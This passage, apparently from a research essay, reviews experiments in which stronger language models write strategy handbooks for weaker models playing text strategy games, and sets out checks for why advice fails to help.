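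Weak models might lose because they misread the long text that describes each position. To check this, the researchers gave nine of the models 200 questions about 40 positions. Some questions asked for a stated fact, such as the number of soldiers the player had. Others required inference, such as which units could attack a certain enemy without moving. All nine models scored between 96% and 100%, and Haiku, the weakest player, scored 97%.

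The quiz results suggest that misreading is an unlikely explanation for Haiku's losses, but they don't show that Haiku could operate the game. The models took the quiz with thinking set to high, while Haiku played the tournament with thinking off. Haiku also gave many orders that failed, which is a separate problem.

### How the adviser wrote the handbooks

Haiku and Luna each practised on a single map against four scripted programs. One moved at random, one concentrated on its economy, one attacked early and one defended. After each round of four games, Sol read the records of all the player's games so far and wrote a handbook of at most eight "skills", each a short piece of advice with a trigger and an action. The player used this handbook in the next round. Each player played 48 practice games over twelve rounds.

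Sol never saw its earlier handbooks, and it received the games without names or dates. The researchers chose this arrangement after an earlier trial with Haiku, in which one adviser revised its previous handbook and another wrote a new one each time. Against Sonnet 4.6, Haiku won 14, 11, 10 and 14 of 20 games with successive revised handbooks, and 15, 17, 17 and 18 with the new ones. After the revising adviser's first session, 89% of its file reads were from the latest round, so it was probably overreacting to a few recent games. The researchers ran each method only once.

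The two players' final handbooks differ considerably. Haiku's sets out one plan: seven or eight workers, a barracks started between turns 17 and 21, one scout, then marauders without a break. One of its eight skills deals only with giving valid orders. Luna gave fewer invalid orders, and its handbook devotes more space to strategy. It recommends 12 to 14 workers, two barracks, and building whichever fighter counters the enemy's most numerous dangerous type.

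### Results against unfamiliar models

The researchers froze the handbooks after 12, 24, 36 and 48 practice games and tested each frozen version in 20 games against Sonnet, Sol and Opus, all with high thinking and no handbook. The adviser received nothing from these games.

Haiku had lost all ten of its tournament games against Sonnet and all ten against Sol. It won 55% of its games against Sonnet with its final handbook, and 45% to 55% against Sol with its last two. Luna won 15% of its games against Sonnet unaided and 55% to 75% with its last two handbooks. Its win rate against Sol rose from zero to 60%. But Opus lost only two of its 160 games against Haiku and Luna with handbooks, both to Luna.

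These tests used the practice map, but a second set of games on five maps suggests that the advice did not depend on that map. After 24 practice games, Haiku won 4 of 20 games against Sonnet on the practice map and 2 of 10 across the five maps. Luna won 8 of 10 against Sonnet across the five maps. The samples are small, but the players seem to have learned more than how to beat four programs on one map.

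### The practice opponent shaped the advice

The five-map games were part of an experiment on what happens when the player practises against only one of the programs. With each handbook, the player faced eight language models, for 80 games in total.

| Practice opponent | Advice in Luna's handbook | Luna's wins after 12 practice games | Luna's wins after 24 | Haiku's wins after 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
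| Defensive program, which builds only soldiers | Continuous marauders | 58 | 63 | 28 |
| All four programs | Scout, then choose a counter | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| Rush program | An ever higher limit on workers | 63 | 44 | 8 |
| Economy program, which builds only marauders | Strikers and nothing else | 32 | 23 | 24 |
| Random program | – | 34 | 19 | 4 |

Luna won 79% of its test games after practising against the Defensive program and 29% after practising against the Economy program. In both cases the adviser had found a sound counter to the practice opponent. The counter to the Defensive program carried over to the test because marauders beat soldiers, and many language models build mostly soldiers. Against the Economy program, Luna lost its first four practice games and won the other 20, so the handbook would have looked excellent from practice results alone. But its strategy did not carry over,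 and in the test 83% of the hits by Luna's basic fighters were in matchups that the rules make unfavourable.

Luna never played the eight models without a handbook. Its tournament results and its unaided games against Sonnet and Sol suggest that it would have won roughly 23 of 80 games, so the striker handbook may have added nothing.

More practice could also make the advice worse. From the second round onwards, Luna won every game against the Rush program, which left the adviser with no losses to learn from. The adviser's recommended worker limit drifted from 8 or 9 to 20 or more, and Luna's wins fell from 63 to 44. *Evolving in the Agent Jungle via History-Informed Opponent Awareness* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a safeguard that might have prevented this. The system tests the old and new advice under identical conditions, against saved versions of past opponents, and adopts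 the new advice only if it improves the result by a set margin.

The choice between the Defensive and Economy programs mattered much less for Haiku (28 wins versus 24). Each combination of player and practice opponent had only one training run, so Luna's large difference may be partly due to one particularly good or bad handbook.

### Why the rules-only handbook failed

Sol might have given Haiku equally good advice without seeing any games. To test this, Artiles and colleagues had Sol write a handbook from the rules alone. They compared it with seven handbooks based on practice games: the original, three that Sol rewrote from the same 48 games, and three from fresh runs. All eight had the same maximum length, and the researchers introduced each to Haiku with the same sentence, which described the contents as lessons from previous games.

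Against Sonnet with high thinking, Haiku won none of its ten games with the rules-only handbook and 35 of 70 with the other seven handbooks. The researchers give a p-value of 0.004, calculated as if all 80 games were independent. But there was only one rules-only handbook, and if all eight handbooks had been equally good, that one would still have had a one in eight chance of coming last. Haiku also won no games against Sonnet without a handbook, so the test could not distinguish useless advice from advice that helped a little, and a weaker opponent would have been more informative.

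The bigger difficulty is that the handbooks differed in more than their evidence. All seven handbooks based on games recommend the same specific plan of six to eight workers, an early barracks and an army of marauders. The rules-only handbook recommends a mixed army, a second barracks if income allows, and expansion "only when rich and secure". Artiles and colleagues suspect that this vagueness was the problem. The rules-only handbook also gives some definite advice that practice would have corrected, such as starting with three to five workers.

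A fair comparison would need two more handbooks, one in which the adviser commits to a single plan without seeing any games, and one that it writes from the games but in hedged language. Luna's striker handbook partly substitutes for the first. It was highly specific, but Luna did badly with it, so a definite plan is not enough if it is wrong. The results don't show whether Haiku could have used the right plan in vaguer words.

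Haiku's gain may also have come partly from fewer rejected orders. In the games Haiku lost unaided, its first fighter typically appeared around turn 51. Its handbook explains where workers must not stand, which building produces which unit, and what to do when an order fails, none of which is strategic advice. Giving Haiku only those parts of the handbook would show how much of the gain they account for.

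### Whose knowledge the handbook contained

The adviser learned from Haiku's own games, so Haiku might have drawn the same lessons itself. The appendix includes several other controls, but none tests a player with a handbook it wrote for itself. Without that comparison, the experiment cannot show how much the stronger model contributed beyond organising the weaker model's experience.

*Learn2Play Bench* (2026) placed AI agents in unfamiliar text games and found that they could discover the rules by playing but struggled to build a strategy from them. In one game, an agent learned which guests could safely stay in which rooms of a haunted inn, then filled the rooms in an order that left a later guest with nowhere to go. If Haiku has the same weakness, experience alone may not have been enough, and the adviser made a real contribution by turning Haiku's games into a plan.

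Yuan, Li and Gonzalez (2026), in *D-Skill*, ran an experiment closer to the missing control, using chess puzzles. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and a stronger one, Haiku 4.5, attempted the same puzzles, and a third model compared their attempts and wrote advice for Qwen. Qwen solved 24.8% of new puzzles unaided, 39.0% with advice written by Sonnet 5, and 32.6% when it had done all the analysis and writing itself. Haiku scored 41.0%, so Sonnet's advice closed 88% of the gap between the two players and Qwen's own advice closed 48%. Advice from the better writer helped more, but even Qwen's own advice drew on Haiku's attempts.

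Yuan and colleagues also used spreadsheet tasks to test how much it matters whose attempts the writer sees. Advice for Qwen closed 38% of the gap when the writer saw only Qwen's attempts, 55% when it saw only the stronger model's, and 85% when it saw both. Sol's position in *TextCraft* resembles the first case. If the result holds for games, Sol might have written better handbooks had it also seen a strong player face the same opponents.

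However, *MIND-Skill* (2026) found no benefit from a stronger writer. A Qwen model averaged 59.1 with instructions it had written itself and 58.9 with instructions by GPT-5.4. The result of a self-written control in one task is therefore a poor guide to its result in another, and an evaluator has to run the control for each game.

The *TextCraft* repeat runs also provide an unplanned comparison of two advisers. Haiku won 16 of 30 games with the handbooks Astra wrote in the three fresh runs, and 19 of 40 with the four handbooks Sol wrote from the original games. Astra is a much better player than Sol and won all ten of their tournament games, but its handbooks were not detectably better. With so few games, a moderate difference could have gone undetected.

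### Beating the model that gave the advice

Using a handbook that Sol had written, Luna won 60% of its games against Sol. Like o3 in the chess study, Sol had more information when it wrote the advice than when it played. It wrote the handbook after studying dozens of finished games, but it began each game against Luna with only the rules.

Sol also apparently didn't play the way it advised Haiku to play. Artiles and colleagues sorted the tournament games into ten types by how they unfolded. Only 16 of Sol's 100 games fit the type it recommended to Haiku, with a marauder-led opening and sustained pressure, compared with 93 of Astra's. The plan Sol wrote for Haiku happened to work well against Sol's own usual play.

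So the result doesn't mean that Luna had become the better player overall. The obvious next test is to give Sol the handbook too. If Sol then won easily, the handbook would explain Luna's success. If the games stayed close, Luna might be better than Sol at carrying out a plan, which would be more surprising.

### Whether the ability to adapt can be handed over

Artiles and colleagues conclude from the defeats against Opus that a stronger model can give a weak one a strategy, but not the ability to adapt it. This fits Haiku's games, in which Haiku opened with marauders and had no further plan once Opus broke up the attack.

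Luna's games fit less well. Luna followed its handbook's instruction to respond to what it saw, building strikers against Opus's marauders, so at least a simple form of adaptation passed from adviser to player. It still lost nearly every game, perhaps because it needed better judgement than any rule can supply, or because it chose the right units but handled them badly.

The tournament gives some support to the second explanation. Fable 5.1, which came second, won three games against Astra by countering its marauders. In one, it saw a marauder on turn 37, ordered a striker on turn 38, pulled its soldiers out of a bad fight and had seven strikers by turn 58. But Fable also built strikers in six games that it lost to the same opening, so recognising the counter was evidently easier than making it work. Astra relied on one opening almost throughout the tournament and beat Opus in all ten of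 their games, so beating Opus didn't require a range of plans.

The five-map games also weaken the claim. Across all the handbooks, the two players won 15 of 200 games against Opus, whose thinking setting the paper does not give for these games. Six of those wins came in Luna's 20 games with its fixed marauder plan. Luna won 3 of 20 with the handbooks that told it to scout and adapt. The difference could be chance, but these results make it hard to argue that adaptability was what Luna lacked.

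More importantly, the adviser never saw a game in which an opponent changed its plan to counter the player's. Three of the four practice programs were fully deterministic. From that evidence, Sol could hardly explain how to recover against Opus, and letting Haiku and Luna practise against adaptive models would be a fairer test. A related benchmark suggests that this might help. In McPheeters's *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (2026), language models had an hour to write a program that plays StarCraft, and the best predictor of a model's score was how many practice games it had played against the strongest programs. This is only a correlation, and better models may also choose better practice.

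An adviser that stays with the player can do some of the adapting for it. Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Player to Master*, trained a helper to rewrite a player's notes after every game of poker. The player, an old model with 14 billion parameters, lost an average of 1.36 chips per game without notes. It lost 0.48 with an accurate description of the opponent's strategy, and won 2.03 with the helper's notes. With those notes, it still won 1.21 when the opponent changed every two games, and 1.25 against an opponent that kept its own notes.

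Cai and colleagues' player never had to revise its notes, because the helper did that between games. Haiku and Luna had to change plans mid-game because of Opus's play. To find out why they failed, an evaluator could save the positions where Opus had just broken up the player's attack and have the player continue from each, once with its handbook and once with a strong model's plan for that position. If the player won with the plan but not with the handbook, it had lacked the right idea. If it followed the plan and still lost, better advice about adapting would not have been enough.

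## Finding out why good advice does not help

Haiku and Luna may have lost to Opus because they lacked the right idea or because they could not carry it out. Any small or negative gain from advice raises the same doubt. It could also mean that the advice was wrong, that the player missed it or didn't notice when it applied, or that the opponent could counter it. The evaluator can't distinguish these causes by the score alone and needs a check for each.

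| Question | Check | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Was the advice correct? | The adviser plays by its own text | It does worse with the text than without |
| Did the player read it? | A quiz on the handbook | The player answers no better than a copy without the handbook |
| Did it recognise the situation? | The player labels saved positions with the advice that applies | Missed cases, or advice applied where it doesn't fit |
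| Could it carry the advice out? | Count illegal and failed moves, and compare stated plans with moves | Many failures, or moves that contradict the plan |
| Did the opponent have an answer? | Repeat the test against other opponents | The gain appears against some of them |

The checks are best run in this order, because a player that never took in the advice will also fail most of the later ones. Before running them, the evaluator should rule out two simpler explanations: there were too few games to show a gain, or the player was already scoring near the maximum.

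### Was the advice correct, and did the player read it?

A strong adviser that plays using its own written advice may correct mistakes in the advice and so hide them. The prompt should therefore tell it to follow the advice even where it disagrees. In a small card game, a program that follows the advice literally is a stricter test. If the advice leaves too many decisions open for anyone to write such a program, it may be correct but too vague to use.

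The quiz should cover things that a player could not guess from the rules. Most current models will probably pass, since the handbook is in their prompt, but a player can take in advice without benefiting from it. *Guessing Without Momentum* reports an experiment with a language model playing ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules players have to discover. The model resumed play from positions in failed attempts, with or without a note about a colour that had briefly appeared on the board. At three of the positions, the model mentioned the colour in 29 of 30 attempts with the note and 9 of 30 without it, yet it completed the level in 14 of 30 attempts either way. At a fourth position, where the original attempt had overlooked the colour and lost, notes raised completions from 9 of 20 to 17 of 20.

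The same experiment shows why replays need a control. In the round that covered all four positions, the model completed the level in 19 of 40 attempts without any note, although every original attempt had failed. If an evaluator replays one lost game with better advice and the model wins, that win is therefore little evidence that the advice helped.

### Did the player recognise the situation?

For the labelling check, the evaluator shows the player perhaps 50 saved positions and asks which piece of advice applies, if any. The set should include some positions that the handbook doesn't cover, because applying advice too widely can do as much harm as missing it. If the player labels badly, the evaluator can rerun the games and tell the player at each turn which piece of advice applies, without naming a move. A much better score would confirm that recognition was the problem.

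The moves themselves can show whether a warning had any effect. Guo, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning*, developed a suitable measure for three games, including a small version of Othello. Beginners at Othello like to flip as many discs as possible, which can leave them short of good moves later. The researchers pick out the "trap" positions, where this greedy move is much worse than the best one, and calculate

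trap avoidance = trap positions where the player's move beats the greedy one / all trap positions

An evaluator whose handbook warns against greedy flipping could compare this share with and without the handbook. If the share rose but the win rate didn't, the evaluator would know that the player had used the warning and was losing games for another reason.

### Could the player carry the advice out?

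Counting illegal moves is easy and often revealing. *Legal Is Not Good* (2026) studies small language models playing a new strategy game. Although the prompt stated a rule about occupied cities, attempts to train in an occupied city made up 75% of one model's invalid moves and 43% of another's. When the researchers allowed only legal moves, the models lost every game to a rule-based program and most games to an opponent that moved at random. A player that makes many illegal moves may thus have a more serious problem choosing among legal ones.

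One such problem is the *knowing-doing gap*, in which a model works out the right thing to do and then does something else. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) measured it with a button-pressing game. Each button pays a random reward around its own hidden average, and the player has 50 turns to collect as much as possible. A standard method scores each button by adding its average reward so far to a bonus that is larger for buttons the player has rarely tried. The player then presses the highest-scoring button.

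The researchers told Gemma2 27B, a model from 2024, to write out this method, calculate the scores and act on them. Over 64 games, its calculations identified the right button 87% of the time. When they did, the model pressed that button in only 21% of cases, and in 58% (64% according to the paper's introduction) it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. A handbook explaining the method would not have helped much, because the model already knew it.

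A weaker model can fail the same test for a different reason. *PaperGuide* (2026) includes a three-button version, in which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct identified the right button in 13.7% of steps and then chose it in 41.6% of those:

knew and did = 13.7% × 41.6% = 5.7%

If this model had always acted on its calculations, the figure would have risen only to 13.7%. Unlike Gemma, which needed help acting on the result, this model mainly needed help with the calculation.

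These models are old, but researchers found similar gaps in 2026. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, 2026) examined open-weight models in games with hidden information. The models' internal activity represented the hidden state more accurately than their answers did, and acting optimally on that internal representation would have improved their results in about 95% of games. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes three cases in which gpt-oss-20b, moving around a small grid, correctly reported that a wall blocked its way but walked into it anyway. The researchers chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how common the problem is. Across 3,194 decisions, reasoning before each move reduced the estimated mismatch between the model's representations and its actions from 0.467 to 0.268. However, the estimate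 relies on a model of gpt-oss-20b's preferences that predicted only 45% of its moves in unfamiliar states.

An evaluator can look for the gap without access to a model's internals. One copy of the player reads the handbook and names the move it implies in each saved position, and another copy plays from the same positions. If the first copy is usually right and the second usually plays something else, more explanation probably won't help, but more thinking time might. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can also avoid the gap by writing its method as a computer program. If the player loses when it chooses each move itself from the handbook, but wins with a program it wrote from the handbook, the advice was good and the player understood it well enough to write it down.

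### Did the opponent have an answer?

The last check repeats the games against opponents with different styles and strengths, with and without the advice. If the advice helps against most opponents but not the original one, that opponent probably has a good reply to the plan. If it helps only against weaker ones, the gain may have been too small to show. Replays like those suggested for the games against Opus can help tell these cases apart.

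### A detailed guide that helped only a little

Two of the five questions hardly arise when a human expert writes the advice and the game has no opponent. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) comes close to this case. Epoch, a research group, had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro play the first five in-game days of Earthborne Rangers, a little-known card-based game about exploring a wilderness. An expert had completed 20 of the 21 possible objectives.

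In the basic version, each model played 10 or 30 times and could keep notes. It had the rulebook, a card database and the map, and was told that only the last fifth of its attempts would count. The models' scores barely improved with practice. In another version, they also received a guide with all the tactical and strategic advice one experienced player could think of. The guide added 2 to 3.5 objectives, depending on the model. Epoch considers this modest, since the guide "essentially hands models the answer key".

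Epoch's account of the models' mistakes suggests that they executed poorly. Fatigue in this game removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. The expert took about 0.6 fatigue per round, which was low enough for 15 rounds a day. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 took 2.1, which left them fewer than eight rounds, and a random player took 3.5. The models often chased objectives without first dealing with the creatures and obstacles that cause fatigue. But these figures come from play without the guide. Measuring fatigue per round in guided play would show whether the models kept making this mistake after being warned about it.

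The guide's wording was also part of the problem. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, Epoch replaced the guide on 27 July 2026 with one that recommends a specific deck and lists explicit steps, and the new guide had a larger effect. The first guide therefore gave away less of the solution than Epoch had thought, and some of the models' apparent inability to use advice was an inability to turn general advice into steps. However, Epoch changed the scoring and the models' memory settings in the same update, so the difference may not be due to the guide alone. The original results also came from only one to three runs per model.

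Newer models have overtaken those in the July results. Since the release of GPT-6 Astra, leading models have scored above the median person on average. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou names Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.2 as the first to improve substantially over ten attempts. Astra's jump in score depended on a card that bypasses much of the game's strategy, and Epoch has since banned the card. Earlier models had used it without working out how much it could do, so one sentence about it in a handbook might have produced a huge gain while showing almost nothing about strategic advice.

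The adviser in Epoch's test was human, but the test is still informative about AI players. An expert at the game wrote the guide, so a small gain is more likely due to the player, or to how the guide was written, than to a bad strategy. An evaluator can compare an AI's advice with such a guide. If a player gains 3 points from an AI's handbook and 25 from a person's, the AI's advice could be much better. If it gains 3 from both, replacing the adviser is unlikely to help. The comparison is imperfect, because an expert may leave out things that seem too obvious to mention.

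### Specific instructions and general guidance

*Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* has the most detailed evidence on how specific to make advice. None of its four tasks is a game, and the trained adviser sees each task before writing the advice, so the results apply only loosely to handbooks. Qwen3-4B, a small model, attempted three of the tasks, and a commercial research agent built on a large model attempted the fourth.

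| Task | Player | Measure | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | Qwen3-4B | Score out of 100 | 54.6 | 63.4 |
| Database queries | Qwen3-4B | Correct queries | 40.0% | 43.1% |
| Expert documents | Qwen3-4B | Checklist items covered | 49.7% | 54.5% |
| Financial research | Large research agent | Grading criteria met | 52.9% | 56.6% |

In the shopping task, the small model often bought the right product in the wrong size or colour. Telling it to inspect all the option buttons and click every required one didn't help. Telling it exactly which button to click for each option before buying, such as "x-large" for size, raised its score by 8.9 points on a validation set. A general reminder to verify the product type made it do worse.

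The large agent benefited from general guidance, such as covering every company named in the question. On a validation set, the full advice raised its score on essential criteria from 63.0% to 69.3%, and removing the general directives lowered it to 62.6%. The paper suggests that a small model has no spare capacity to decide when a general rule applies, so a specific instruction helps by removing the need to decide.

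This is plausible, but no task included both players, so the difference could also come from the tasks. The small model also improved on database queries and expert documents, where the directives were general, although the adviser had picked the ones that seemed to fit each question. In Cui and colleagues' chess study, the concept keywords helped the weaker player but not the stronger one, which is the opposite pattern.

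The database task also shows how to separate the adviser's failures from the player's. The player gained 3.1 points with the adviser's help. It gained 11.3 when the researchers chose the best of nine strategies for each question in hindsight and ran it again, so it could evidently have used better advice than it received. But it also misapplied some of the advice, for example by adding a table to a query that didn't need it, and these errors caused most of the harm.

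*Guessing Without Momentum* offers a cleaner comparison because it tests one model in the same positions. The researchers chose five points where the model had made a damaging error and counted how often its next step matched that of a successful attempt. With five sentences of general advice to check its work, it matched in 18 of 80 replies, no better than with no advice. With a note stating the fact it had missed, it matched in 54 of 80. But when the researchers combined such notes with other aids over whole games, the average score was 19.19, compared with 18.84 without them, a difference well within chance. A benchmark that scored only the next move would have greatly overestimated how much the notes helped over a whole game.

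### Testing several levels of detail

A benchmark that allows only general advice may understate how much a weak player can gain. *TextCraft*'s rules-only handbook, with its hedged recommendations, may have failed partly for this reason. If detailed instructions are allowed, however, the benchmark may instead measure how well the weak player follows them. In the shopping task, the instructions to click particular options raised the share of perfect purchases from 3.8% to 19.4%, and adding the rest of the advice raised it only to 23.2%. A simple text search could have produced those instructions, since the customer's request already named the size and colour.

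The evaluator can avoid choosing between these errors by testing the same strategy at several levels of detail. The adviser first writes step-by-step instructions, then cuts them down to rules with conditions ("if you hold two jacks, raise"), and finally to principles. Writing the most detailed version first helps keep the strategy the same across versions. The evaluator can pad the shorter versions with unrelated text to make them all the same length. These invented results are gains in win rate, in percentage points. The last column shows the gains after a change to the game's rules that makes some of the step-by-step instructions wrong.

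| Level of detail | Stronger player | Weaker player | Weaker player, changed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles | +14 | +2 | +1 |
| Rules with conditions | +17 | +9 | +5 |
| Step-by-step instructions | +18 | +24 | −6 |

An evaluator who saw only the first row would conclude that the weaker player can hardly use advice, and one who saw only the third would conclude that it uses advice better than the stronger player. The last column suggests that the weaker player mostly follows steps, since its large gain turns into a loss once some of them are wrong. Its gain from rules with conditions is more durable, so that version is probably the best one to give it if the game might change. An evaluator who can test only two levels should keep the principles and the step-by-step instructions, because the difference between them shows how much the player depends on the adviser to work out the details.
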